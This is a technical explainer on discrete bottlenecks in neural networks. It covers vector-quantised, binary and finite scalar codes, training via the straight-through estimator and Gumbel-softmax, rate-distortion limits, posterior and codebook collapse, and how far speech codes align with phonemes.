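# Discrete bottlenecks in neural networks: vector-quantised and binary codes, what they cost in generation, and whether people can read them

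## What a discrete bottleneck is and what it costs

A discrete bottleneck is a point in a neural network where the signal must take one of a finite number of values. Elsewhere in the network, each layer passes the next a vector, a list of real numbers that can change by any amount. At the bottleneck, the network replaces the vector with a code from a fixed set. Engineers build these bottlenecks mainly because sequences of codes are convenient to generate. A model that can predict the next word can also predict the next code, and so produce pictures or speech. The other attraction is that a person might be able to read the codes, which is hard to do with several hundred real numbers.

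Discrete bottlenecks are usually used in an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to copy an input through a narrow channel. The encoder turns the input, such as a photograph, into one or more codes, and the decoder turns the codes back into a photograph. The codes are called latent variables because they aren't in the data and the network has to learn them. To generate a new photograph, there is no input to encode, so the codes must come from a prior, a probability distribution over codes that is either fixed in advance or learned by a second model. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) describes this arrangement for continuous latent variables. Its model generates data by drawing a code from the prior and passing it through the decoder. In many discrete versions, the codes come from a learned table of vectors called the codebook.

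### Quantising one vector three ways

Vector quantisation (VQ) replaces an encoder's output with the nearest entry in a codebook. For example, if the output is (0.9, 0.2) and the codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the nearest entry is (1, 0), at a squared distance of (0.9 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.05. The squared distances to the other entries are 1.45, 3.65 and 2.25. The decoder therefore receives (1, 0) and has no access to the 0.9 or the 0.2. The VQ-VAE in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) is built on this lookup, with codebooks of 512 entries for photographs and speech.

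Binary quantisation needs no codebook. It keeps only the sign of each coordinate, so (0.9, 0.2) becomes (1, 1), or the bit string 11. The squared error here is 0.65, thirteen times that of the codebook, but the comparison depends on the vector. For (0.9, 0.8), the two errors are swapped. With d coordinates there are 2^d codes, so 32 coordinates give more than four billion codes, and the network stores none of them. Some models compute the bits by a threshold, as here, while others turn each coordinate into a probability and sample the bit. In another variant, which the survey *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) compares with the plain one, the network first scales the vector to length one, so the codes lie on a sphere.

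Finite scalar quantisation (FSQ) rounds each coordinate to one of a few levels. *Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a replacement for VQ. The network first squashes each coordinate into a bounded range, since otherwise the number of levels would be unlimited. For five levels the formula is round(2 tanh(z)), where tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out at −1 and 1. For 0.9 this gives 1.43, which rounds to 1, and for 0.2 it gives 0.39, which rounds to 0. The pair (0.9, 0.2) therefore gets the code (1, 0), one of 25 points on the grid. In general, d coordinates with L levels each give L^d codes, and the number of levels can differ between coordinates. For example, Mentzer and colleagues use 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 grid points where an earlier image generator had a codebook of 1,024.

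Unlike a grid, a learned codebook can put its entries wherever the data lie. Mentzer and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because the encoder and decoder are flexible enough to fit the data to the grid. In their experiments, replacing VQ with FSQ worsened each task's own metrics by between 0.5 and 3 per cent, but with large codebooks VQ did worse than FSQ. In *When Worse is Better*, however, Ramanujan, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) found that carefully trained VQ beat FSQ at every codebook size they tried. The ranking probably depends on how well the codebook is trained, a step that FSQ removes.

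### Training through a step with no slope

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error. Rounding makes this fail because small changes usually don't affect the rounded value. In the example, the rounded value stays at 0 as the second coordinate rises from 0.2 to about 0.255, then jumps to 1. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is infinite. Signs and codebook lookups have the same problem. With any of these, every encoder weight would get a gradient of zero from the reconstruction error and stop learning.

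The straight-through estimator gets round this by using the rounded value in the forward pass, then copying the gradient across in the backward pass as if the rounding had not happened. Programmers write it as x + sg(round(x) − x), where sg ("stop gradient") marks a quantity to be treated as a constant when taking derivatives. The two x's cancel in the forward pass, leaving round(x), while only the first x contributes to the derivative in the backward pass, making it 1.

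Suppose that in the FSQ example a larger second coordinate would reduce the decoder's error, and the gradient of the error there is −1. The estimator passes this gradient back through the rounding unchanged. Backpropagation then multiplies it by the slope of the squashing function at 0.2, which is 1.92, to give −1.92. If a training step of size 0.05 acts directly on the encoder's output, the coordinate rises from 0.2 to about 0.296. After squashing, this rounds to 1, so the next forward pass sends a different code.

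Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, named the straight-through estimator and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They noted that it is biased, meaning that on average it differs from the true gradient. Its sign is guaranteed to be right with a single layer of on-off neurons, but not with more layers. The straight-through version still had the lowest test error, 1.39 per cent, of the seven they compared on a digit classifier with on-off gates. In a vector-quantised network, the program copies the gradient from the decoder's input to the encoder's output. The codebook entries get no gradient this way, so the VQ-VAE's loss has extra terms that pull entries and encoder outputs together.

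The main alternative is Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. It replaces the hard choice among K codes with a soft mixture of them. If the encoder gives code i the probability π_i, then the weight of code i in the mixture is

y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ)

where each g is a random draw from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel) and τ is a temperature. Taking the code with the largest log π_i + g_i would be an exact random draw from the encoder's distribution, and the formula is a smooth stand-in for that. At low temperature nearly all the weight falls on one code but the gradients are very noisy. At high temperature the gradients are steady and the mixture looks nothing like a code. Jang and colleagues start high and cool down. On handwritten digits, with twenty latent variables of ten values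 each, their method reached a loss of 101.5 nats, against 110.9 for the straight-through estimator (a nat is about 1.44 bits, and lower is better). A hybrid with a hard code going forward and the soft gradient going back scored 107.8. The hybrid is still in use: *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies it to simulations in which one reaction fires at a time, and finds it effective in spite of the bias.

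Soft mixtures impose no bottleneck as long as their weights stay soft, because the weights are real numbers. Van den Oord and colleagues tried training with a related softening of VQ and found that the decoder could always invert it, so no quantisation took place.

### How much the codes can carry

A hard bottleneck comes with a limit that anyone can compute in advance. Say the encoder produces codes at N positions, each from a stock of K. There are K^N possible strings. Write X for the input, Z for the string of codes and Y for the output, and let H stand for entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify a value. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits that knowing the output saves in identifying the input. Then

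I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X) ≤ H(Z) ≤ log₂ K^N = N log₂ K

The first step holds because the output depends on the input only through the codes, so later processing can't add information about the input. H(Z|X) is the uncertainty left about the codes once the input is known. It can't be negative, so dropping it can't lower the total. The last step holds because entropy is greatest when all strings are equally likely. For binary codes with d bits per position, the limit is N × d bits.

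The first step fails most easily in practice. If the decoder can see part of the input by another route, as a language model sees the earlier words of a text, the limit applies only to the information the codes add, and the output can share more than that with the input.

For the VQ-VAE on photographs, N is 32 × 32 and K is 512, so each image passes through 1,024 × 9 = 9,216 bits. The raw image has 128 × 128 pixels with three colours at 8 bits each, or 393,216 bits, about 43 times as many. Van den Oord and colleagues also compressed video-game frames into three codes each, or 27 bits. Much of the room layout survived, but the networks generated new wall textures. The bottleneck limits how much information about a particular input can reach the output, but not how rich or sharp the output looks.

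Codes usually carry less information than the maximum because the encoder uses some more often than others. Four codes used with frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 carry an average of 1.75 bits each, rather than the maximum of 2. The shortfall is much larger in codebook collapse, where many entries go unused.

Engineers describe the resulting trade-off in terms of rate and distortion. Rate is the information the codes carry, in bits per position, per image or per second. Distortion is the error left when the decoder rebuilds the input. It can be measured as a squared distance, like the 0.05 above, or as the negative log-probability that the decoder gives to the true input. For the second measure, Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) prove in *Fixing a Broken ELBO* that H − D ≤ I(X; Z) ≤ R, where H is the entropy of the data, D the distortion and R the rate. At the extremes, a model can send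 everything (R = H, D = 0), or send nothing and leave a powerful decoder to model the data unaided (R = 0, D = H).

### The variational bound, and codes that go unused

Alemi and colleagues' R is an average KL divergence, and this comes from the training objective that Kingma and Welling introduced for variational autoencoders (VAEs), in which the encoder outputs a distribution over codes. One would like to maximise log p(x), the log-probability of the data under the model, but computing it means summing over every possible code. The variational bound is a computable quantity that never exceeds it:

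log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for input x, p(z) is the prior, and p(x|z) is the decoder. The first term is the expected log-likelihood, averaged over codes drawn from the encoder, and it rewards good reconstruction. The second is the KL divergence, Σ q(z|x) log(q(z|x)/p(z)) over all codes z, which penalises the encoder for departing from the prior. With a single bit and a fair-coin prior, the KL divergence is 1 bit if the encoder gives one value probability 1, and 0.53 bits if it gives the two values probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If it gives both values probability 0.5 for every input, the KL divergence is zero, but the code carries no information about the input.

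The average KL divergence from the prior overstates how much information the code carries about the input. *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) splits it into the mutual information I(X; Z) and a mismatch, which is the KL divergence between the overall mix of codes that the encoder produces and the prior. In a VQ-VAE, the encoder picks one code for each input and the prior is uniform during training, so the KL divergence is always log K, where K is the number of codes. If the encoder sent the same code for every input, the KL divergence would still be log K, but all of it would be mismatch.

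In an ordinary VAE the KL divergence often falls to zero. When this happens, which is called posterior collapse, the encoder's distribution matches the prior and the decoder ignores the latent code. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) trained a recurrent network, which predicts each word from the words before, to decode sentences from a continuous code for the whole sentence. The KL divergence ended at zero in almost every training run. They explain that early in training it is easier for the decoder to learn from the previous words than from a noisy code, and once the decoder stops using the code, almost no gradient reaches the encoder. They got the decoder to make some use of the code by raising the weight of the KL term slowly from zero and by hiding some of the previous words. The effect was small. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection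 of news text, the model's total loss per sentence was 101, of which 2 was KL divergence, compared with 100 for a plain language model. The code lowered the total loss only when they hid all the previous words from both models, which gave 125 with the code and 135 without it.

Collapse can also come from the training objective itself, not only from bad luck in training. Alemi and colleagues built a toy problem with a hidden coin that carries exactly 0.5 nats about the observations, and a decoder strong enough to model the data alone. The bound equals −(D + R), so it has the same value whether the model sends half a nat through the code or leaves the decoder to model the data alone. Training on this bound gave a rate of 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model to hit a rate of 0.5, it reached 0.4999 and recovered the coin. Both versions matched the data distribution. *Posterior Collapse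 as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a threshold for collapse, which sets in when the noise variance assumed in the decoder exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance (the variance of the data along its most variable direction). The derivation assumes Gaussian codes and a Gaussian decoder, so the threshold doesn't carry over to discrete codes, but collapse can probably be the stable solution there too. Researchers are still looking for cures, and *λ-VAE* (2026) offers one for full and partial collapse.

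A common remedy is free bits, from *Improving Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* (2016). It splits the latent variable into groups and replaces each group's KL divergence in the loss with max(λ, KL), where λ is the allowance. If λ is 2 bits, a group that carries 0.5 bits and one that carries 1.9 bits both add 2 bits to the loss, so carrying less doesn't lower this term. Above 2 bits, a group adds its actual KL. A single allowance can also cover the whole latent variable, but then, according to *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022), a few dimensions normally use most of it and the rest carry little.

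### Three costs in generation

A discrete bottleneck can hurt a generative model in three ways, and a single benchmark score tends to mix them up.

The most obvious problem is *lost detail*. Quantisation erases the difference between (0.9, 0.2) and every other vector that maps to the same code. Researchers can measure this loss without a prior by encoding real inputs, decoding them and comparing the results with the originals. Mentzer and colleagues note that the whole system would match the quality of these reconstructions if its prior were perfect.

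*Prediction difficulty* arises because no prior models the codes perfectly. Codes drawn uniformly at random would almost never decode to a picture, so van den Oord and colleagues fit a second network, the prior, to the codes after the VQ-VAE has finished training. Some sets of codes are harder to predict than others, and finer codes, which lose less detail, leave more to predict. Mentzer and colleagues measure this difficulty by compression. A model that gives a string of codes the probability p can store it in −log₂ p bits, so the average number of bits shows how much remains unpredictable. For the 32 × 32 grid, a uniform prior needs all 9,216 bits, and any reduction comes from structure the second network has learned. Ramanujan and colleagues also treat the lowest loss the second network can reach as a separate quantity alongside rate and distortion.

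The last drawback is reliance on *training-only information*. In training, the codes come from an encoder that has processed the output the decoder must produce, but at generation they come from the prior. Bowman and colleagues decoded points partway between the codes of two sentences in a plain autoencoder, which has no prior, and got strings like "horses are to buy any groceries". The decoder had learned to use only the encoder's codes. The KL term counteracts this by penalising every bit by which the encoder departs from the prior. Free bits remove that penalty up to the allowance, so they prevent posterior collapse but may bring this problem back. This is a practical risk for models like the one in *The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025), a language model that conditions its text on random latent variables. Soft Gumbel mixtures create a similar problem if the decoder comes to depend on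 mixing weights that vanish once the codes are hard.

Prediction difficulty and reliance on training-only information are easy to confuse because a perfect prior would fix both. The first is a problem with the prior, while the second is a problem with the decoder, which can depend on the codes heavily or lightly. After posterior collapse the decoder ignores the codes, so it makes no difference whether they are right or wrong.

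### When a code is readable

Rate and distortion do not determine what a code's bits mean. Suppose an encoder describes pictures in two bits, the first for cat (0) or dog (1) and the second for day (0) or night (1). Now replace the second bit with one that is 1 when exactly one of the original bits is 1, which happens for cats at night and dogs by day. The decoder can recover the original bit with one simple operation, so distortion stays the same, and so does the rate under a fair-coin prior. Training on rate and distortion therefore does not favour the version that a person can read.

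The common belief that discrete codes are easier to interpret needs its own evidence. Jang and colleagues repeat it in their introduction, citing earlier work, but their experiments measure likelihood, classification and speed, not interpretability. A code should be called readable if it passes three tests.

A code is *consistent* if it keeps one meaning across inputs. A fair test is to name the code based on some inputs, then count how often the name fits new ones. The scrambled second bit fails because neither "day" nor "night" fits it for both animals.

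A code has *distinctness* if no other code duplicates it. If forty codes all appear on grass, each may be consistent, but a reader can't say why the encoder produced number 17 rather than number 212. Either the forty differ in some way that the label "grass" doesn't capture, or the choice among them is arbitrary.

A code has a *causal effect* if setting it by hand, with everything else unchanged, alters the output as its meaning predicts. Correlation isn't enough to show this, because a code can track night-time faithfully while the decoder gets the darkness from other codes. The test also needs a comparison with codes changed at random, since almost any change will alter something in the output. It should set the code to a chosen value rather than just flip it. Flipping the scrambled bit with the animal held fixed always turns day to night or night to day, so the bit seems to control the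 time of day. But setting it to 1 gives night for cats and day for dogs.

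## VQ-VAE: codes learned from raw speech and images

The VQ-VAE was one of the first networks with discrete codes to come close to a continuous VAE on photographs. Van den Oord and colleagues trained versions on photographs, video-game frames and raw speech, without labelling what any code should mean.

### Three losses for three parts

Write z for the encoder's output and e for the nearest codebook entry. The training loss is

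L = −log p(x|e) + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²

The first term, the reconstruction loss, trains the decoder directly and the encoder through the straight-through estimator. It gives the codebook no gradient. (The published formula omits the minus sign this term needs, since training minimises the loss.) The second term trains only the codebook, by pulling the chosen entry towards the encoder's output. The third, the commitment loss, trains only the encoder, by pulling its output towards the chosen entry. Nothing else constrains the scale of the encoder's outputs, so without this term they could keep growing faster than the codebook adapts.

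The last two terms measure the same distance, but the codebook term moves the entry and the commitment term moves the output. In the earlier example, the output is (0.9, 0.2) and the entry is (1, 0). With a step size of 0.1 and the paper's setting of β = 0.25, the codebook term moves the entry to (0.98, 0.04), while the commitment term moves the output a quarter as far, to (0.905, 0.19). The exact value of β seems not to matter much, as results hardly changed for values between 0.1 and 2.0.

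The appendix gives another way to train the codebook. If one could collect every output assigned to entry i, the entry with the smallest total squared distance would be their average, which is how the k-means clustering algorithm works. Training only processes a small batch at a time, so the network keeps running totals instead:

N_i ← γN_i + (1 − γ)n_i

m_i ← γm_i + (1 − γ)Σ_j z_ij

e_i = m_i / N_i

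Here n_i is the number of outputs in the batch assigned to entry i, the sum runs over those outputs, and γ is 0.99. Suppose an entry at (1, 0) has a running count of 10 and is assigned ten outputs from a new batch that average (0.9, 0.2). The entry moves to (0.999, 0.002), one per cent of the way to that average. If an entry is assigned no outputs, its running count and running sum shrink by the same factor and it stays where it is, which helps explain how parts of a codebook can go unused. Van den Oord and colleagues did not use this update in their experiments.

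### Why the KL term is a constant

During training the prior is uniform, so each of the K codes has probability 1/K. The encoder gives probability 1 to the nearest code and 0 to all others, which leaves a single term in the sum that defines the KL divergence:

KL = 1 × log(1 ÷ (1/K)) = log K

With 512 codes, this comes to 9 bits per position, regardless of the input or the encoder's weights. The loss above omits it because a constant has no gradient.

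The VQ-VAE is said to avoid posterior collapse because its encoder, unlike that of an ordinary VAE, can't lower the KL term by sending less. Van den Oord and colleagues tested this on video-game frames. A first VQ-VAE turned each 84 × 84 frame into a 21 × 21 grid of codes, or 3,969 bits. A second compressed that grid into the three codes mentioned earlier, each from its own codebook of 512 entries. The second model's decoder was a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each element of a grid from the elements before it. Decoders of this kind can model such frames without any code and usually cause collapse. This one still used the three codes, whose 27 bits can distinguish about 134 million scenes.

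A constant KL term removes one cause of collapse but doesn't force the codes to be informative. It also allots the same number of bits to a blank wall as to a crowded street. Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues (2019) point out this second limitation in *Preventing posterior collapse with δ-VAEs*. They instead use continuous codes and set a minimum KL divergence, letting the divergence rise above that minimum for more complicated inputs.

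### Fitting the prior afterwards

After training the VQ-VAE with a uniform prior, van den Oord and colleagues fit a better one to its codes in a second stage. This second network breaks the probability of a string of codes into a chain:

p(z) = p(z₁) × p(z₂|z₁) × p(z₃|z₁, z₂) × …

To generate an image or a sound, a second network draws the codes one at a time, each given the ones before it, and the decoder turns the finished string into the output. The second network is a PixelCNN for images and, for speech, a WaveNet, which does the same job along a time axis. "Neural Discrete Representation Learning" leaves joint training of the two stages to future work.

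The codes form a much shorter sequence than the raw data. A 128 × 128 photograph is reduced from 49,152 colour values to 1,024 codes, so the PixelCNN can use its capacity for the overall composition instead of fine detail in neighbouring pixels. In speech, 2.56 seconds of audio shrink from 40,960 samples to 320 codes. Van den Oord and colleagues report that speech generated this way contains clear words and parts of sentences, whereas a WaveNet trained on the raw waveform produces babble. They judged this by ear, but the difference is large.

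Razavi and colleagues measured how much a fitted prior lowers the rate. They trained one alongside their continuous model without letting it influence the encoder or decoder. On small photographs it cut the rate by more than half, or about 30 bits per image, with no loss of performance.

### What the codes cost on images

The main measurement of how much performance the discrete codes lose comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. The score, in bits per dimension, is the number of bits needed to store an image using the model, divided by the image's 3,072 colour values, so lower is better. With the same encoder and decoder design, the continuous VAE scored 4.51 and the VQ-VAE 4.67. VIMCO, an earlier method for training discrete codes that draws many encoder samples per input (50 in this test), scored 5.14. Over a whole image, the VQ-VAE needed about 490 more bits than the continuous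 model, or 3.5 per cent, and VIMCO needed about 1,940 more. All three scores are bounds, so the true gaps could be somewhat different.

Quantisation therefore worsened the results only slightly, but neither model was good by the standards of the time. Razavi and colleagues list networks that predict pixels one by one, without a latent code, at between 2.83 and 3.03 bits per dimension. Van den Oord and colleagues expected this and wrote that the best likelihoods would come from a powerful decoder with no codes. They argued that codes are useful for generating long sequences and for representing what matters in the data.

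For the larger photographs, van den Oord and colleagues reported compression instead of likelihood. Each 9-bit code replaces a 4 × 4 pixel patch (384 raw bits), and the reconstructions look slightly blurrier than the originals. The researchers suggested that a loss closer to human perception than squared pixel error might help, and later image tokenizers used such losses.

### Codes that line up with phonemes

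For speech, the decoder receives the speaker's identity along with the codes, so the codes don't need to represent the voice. To test this, van den Oord and colleagues encoded a sentence from one speaker and decoded it with another speaker's identity. The voice changed but the words stayed the same. The intonation changed even when they used the original speaker's identity, so the codes had lost some of the delivery.

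They then compared the codes with phonemes, the basic sounds that distinguish words, such as the vowels in "beg" and "bag". This model had 128 codes, so each carried at most 7 bits, and it produced 25 codes a second, for a maximum of 175 bits a second. They matched each code with the phoneme it most often accompanied, out of 41. This matching gave the right phoneme 49.3 per cent of the time. If the codes were uninformative, the best strategy would be to always guess the most common phoneme, which would be right 7.2 per cent of the time.

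This is striking for a network that was never given phoneme labels, but it is weak evidence that a person can read the codes. Someone using the table would be wrong about half the time, so the codes are partly consistent at best. The table is also limited as evidence of distinctness, because 128 codes share 41 labels. At least 88 codes therefore have the same label as another code, and the table doesn't show how those differ. Speaker conversion doesn't show the causal effect of swapping one code for another, because it changes the speaker identity and keeps the codes fixed.

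The 49.3 per cent figure may understate the match. Van den Oord and colleagues mention in a footnote that the meaning of a code may depend on the codes before it. If so, a table of pairs or triples would score higher, which would show that the string as a whole encodes the phonemes but that a single code has no fixed meaning. The ceiling is also below 100 per cent. Chorowski, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders*, trained a network of the same design as their encoder, also at 25 outputs a second, to predict phonemes from labelled speech, and it reached 80 per cent.

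Chorowski and colleagues also ran a stricter version of the table test, building the table on one set of recordings and scoring it on another. Accuracy was 58.6 per cent with 256 codes and 64.5 per cent with 32,768, against 16 per cent for always guessing silence. The improvement over 2017 required changes to the encoder's input and to training. In shorter training runs, the encoder scored 48.1 per cent with raw waveforms and 56.2 per cent with standard speech-recognition features, which discard pitch. Copying codes at random onto neighbouring time steps during training also helped, because it stopped the network from using a run of adjacent codes as one unit.

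Their results show a trade-off between consistency and distinctness. With 32,768 codes there are about 800 for each phoneme, and Chorowski and colleagues concede that it is impractical to give each one a separate meaning. In *Discrete Acoustic Space for an Efficient Sampling in Neural Text-To-Speech*, Strong, Rohnke and colleagues (2021) describe the same trade-off in an Amazon system that used codes for the speaking style of a whole utterance. They found small codebooks easy to interpret, with clearly separated styles, but the speech sounded worse, and acceptable quality required at least 512 codes. This is their impression from development work, not a measurement of interpretability.

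Their listening test shows that discrete codes can improve generation. Each system spoke every test sentence using a single typical code, since there was no recording to encode. Listeners rated naturalness at 67.99 for the continuous VAE, 70.73 for a VQ-VAE with 8,192 codes, and 75.33 for a version that picked one code from each of eight codebooks. Averaging continuous codes to get a typical one probably blends features that no real utterance combines, whereas the discrete systems look up an entry that the decoder was trained on.

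### How far the verdict depends on the metric

A table is only one way to measure how well codes match phonemes. In *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language*, Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues (2021) applied four metrics to two kinds of network, each with codebooks of 32 to 1,024 entries. One was a VQ-VAE, and the other learned to match spoken captions with photographs and had its discrete bottleneck after the first, second or third recurrent layer. They trained each version three times and compared it with untrained copies.

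The *diagnostic classifier* is a simple model that predicts the phoneme from the code, much like the table. *Normalised mutual information* (NMI) is the information that codes and phonemes share, divided by the average of their entropies. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) tests whether pairs of utterances with similar phoneme strings also have similar code strings. *ABX* uses three short clips, for example two recordings of "beg" and one of "bag", and counts an error if the codes for one "beg" are closer to those for "bag" than to those for the other "beg".

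For the caption network, classifier and NMI scores were best with large codebooks. RSA scores were best with medium-sized ones when the bottleneck came after the first layer, and size had a much smaller effect on ABX. For the VQ-VAE, RSA and ABX scores got worse as the codebook grew, while the other two metrics barely changed. Someone choosing a codebook size could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same networks, depending on the metric.

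Higy and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the length of the clips. On the caption network, the correlation between ABX and RSA was only 0.16 when RSA used whole utterances, but 0.93 when both used clips of three phonemes. Clips that short have few codes, so if the codebook is large, two recordings of "beg" may have no code in common, which makes them as far apart as "beg" and "bag". ABX counts such a tie as half an error, even if each code reliably indicates its phoneme. Higy and colleagues also suggest that RSA drops when codes carry information besides phonemes, such as who is speaking, while a classifier can ignore that information.

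Chorowski and colleagues found that quantisation removed nearly all speaker information, but Higy and colleagues could still identify speakers to some degree from how often each code occurred in the VQ-VAE's output. The networks and tests were different, so both may be right, but a discrete bottleneck isn't guaranteed to separate words cleanly from voice. The match with phonemes was modest on every metric. The best RSA correlations were about 0.3 and the best NMI was slightly above 0.25, which Higy and colleagues call "moderate at best".

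More recent figures look much better, partly because researchers calculate them differently. *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks* (Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet, 2026) studies Mimi, a codec that turns speech into codes for language models. Mimi describes each 80 milliseconds of speech with eight codes, one from each of eight codebooks, and its developers trained the first codebook to carry the content of the speech. The paper reports a phone-normalised mutual information of 0.84 for that codebook, against 0.22 to 0.29 for shuffled codes. This measure divides the shared information by the entropy of the phonemes alone, so it doesn't penalise duplicate codes. Suppose there are 32 equally common phonemes, and each has eight equally common codes of its own. The phonemes have 5 bits of entropy, the codes have 8, and the shared information is 5 bits. The phone-normalised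 score is then 5/5 = 1, while NMI is 5/6.5 = 0.77.

Saloev and colleagues measured duplication separately. The average code went with its main phoneme 89 per cent of the time, but each phoneme had about six codes. The set of codes for a phoneme also changed between the two sentences in the study. On a scale where 0 means identical use of codes and 0.69 means no overlap, the average difference was 0.61, compared with 0.14 when they shuffled the sentences together. They conclude that the codes depend on how a sound is pronounced in its context. The 89 per cent figure is probably inflated because every speaker read the same two sentences, so a code that tracked a particular stretch of a sentence would also appear tied to one phoneme.

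They also changed codes by hand, which the 2017 experiments did not do. A speech recogniser got 49.3 per cent of words wrong on Mimi's ordinary output (coincidentally the same number as the 2017 accuracy figure). Replacing one code from the first codebook left the error rate unchanged, while replacing all of that codebook's codes with a constant raised it to 70.1 per cent. The test was small, with eight sentences from one speaker, but it suggests that the first codebook matters as a whole. Nobody set a code to a chosen phoneme and checked that listeners heard it.

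### MELD: letting past audio carry the detail

Codes that follow phonemes are easier for a language model to predict. *ReLMCodec* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quantised 24 speech representations with the same 8,192-entry design and trained the same language model on each set of codes. The model tended to predict the next code correctly more often when the representation had grouped sounds more clearly by phoneme before quantisation (a rank correlation of 0.91).

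Phonemes alone don't make intelligible speech, however. In *The WER Trap*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compressed speech to five codes a second, each chosen from 16,384, or at most 70 bits a second. A recogniser could still recover the words from the codes, but speech generated from them was unintelligible, even with the correct timing supplied. The usual way to supply the missing articulation is to send more codes.

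Yeh, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MELD*, get the detail from the audio that came before. Their model generates a mel spectrogram, a series of frames that each describe the energy in 80 frequency bands, at 62.5 frames a second. With x_t for the current frame, x_<t for the earlier frames, y for the text to speak and z_t for a code, each step has two parts:

p(x_t, z_t | x_<t, y) = p(z_t | x_<t, y) × p(x_t | z_t, x_<t, y)

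The model first draws a code, then generates the frame from that code, the text and all earlier frames. The earlier frames already contain the voice and acoustics, so the code only has to determine what comes next. One code per frame from a codebook of 8,192 is enough, which is at most 13 bits a frame, or about 810 bits a second. The codec in the comparison system uses twelve codes at each step, up to 6,000 bits a second.

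Training also differs from the two-stage recipe. The codebook comes from k-means on spectrogram frames and stays frozen. Training samples a code for each frame instead of taking the nearest entry, and closer entries are more likely to be chosen. The language model is the prior and is trained together with the decoder, so the KL term is no longer constant. This term measures how badly the language model predicts the next code from the text and past audio, and training reduces it.

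Yeh and colleagues tested the model by giving it three seconds of a recording and the text of the rest. Two speech recognisers then transcribed the result, with these word error rates:

| System | Code | Word error rate, % (two recognisers) |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | – | 2.2 / 1.6 |
| MELD | one discrete code per frame | 2.4 / 1.9 |
| Spectrogram model without a code | none | 4.7 / 4.2 |
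| MELLE, as reproduced by Yeh and colleagues | continuous (Gaussian) | 4.8 / 4.2 |
| Codec language model | twelve discrete codes per step | 5.3 / 4.8 |

Here the discrete bottleneck clearly improves on both no code and a continuous one. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to how the models handle silence. Once a Gaussian model predicts a silent frame, nearly every sample near that prediction is also silent, so the pause lasts too long. A discrete distribution always includes some codes for sound. The size of the gain is less certain, because they could not reproduce MELLE's published results and because MELD relies on two additions. Without a penalty on recently used codes, its error rates rise to 3.1 and 2.6, and without a training term that discourages slow change, they rise to 6.0 and 3.7.

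Discrete codes helped in producing speech, but when the same model transcribes speech, Yeh and colleagues feed it the continuous frames with no bottleneck on the input. On the cleaner of two test sets it got 4.2 per cent of words wrong, compared with 6.4 per cent for the codec model, which had to recognise speech from discrete codes. On the harder set it got 10.0 per cent wrong, compared with 16.4 for the codec model.

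Yeh and colleagues set the code's vector to zero during generation to check that the decoder had not learned to ignore the codes. The word error rate rose from 2.4 to 52.3 per cent. The decoder clearly depends on receiving a code, although a zero vector never appeared in training, and that alone could raise the error rate. Doubling or halving the codebook did not change the error rate, probably because the earlier frames supply whatever a coarser code leaves out. Each MELD codebook entry is a spectrum, so anyone can plot it. But the generated frame also depends on everything before it, and Yeh and colleagues did not test whether a given code produces the same sound in different contexts.

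## Codebook collapse: codes and dimensions that go unused

Enlarging a codebook should reduce the detail lost in quantisation, but the network may not use the extra entries. Zeng and Shi (2026) report this in *Transporting Quantiles to Codebook* for a VQGAN on small photographs. A VQGAN is a VQ-VAE that also trains against a second network, which tries to tell reconstructions from real images. When they enlarged the codebook from 1,024 entries to 10,240, the number in use fell from 467 to 280 and the reconstructions got worse. *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026) reports an extreme case in a system for sharing sensor data between vehicles, where only four of the 1,024 entries were getting significant updates by the eleventh pass through the training data.

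### How an entry falls out of use

Each training step of an ordinary VQ-VAE updates only the codebook entries that inputs in the batch selected. It also changes the encoder's weights, which shifts the encoder's output for every input, including those outside the batch. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Stationarity* that this encoder drift is the root cause of collapse.

Suppose the encoder uses the earlier codebook, with entries at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and maps one photograph to (0.1, 0.9). The nearest entry is (0, 1), at a squared distance of 0.02. The network then trains on other photographs, none of which select (0, 1), and the encoder drifts until it maps the first photograph to (0.6, 0.4). The entry at (0, 1) hasn't moved, so its squared distance is now 0.72, and the photograph switches to (1, 0), which is closer at 0.32. Unless another input selects (0,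 1), that entry gets no more updates, and further drift can move the encoder's outputs even farther from it.

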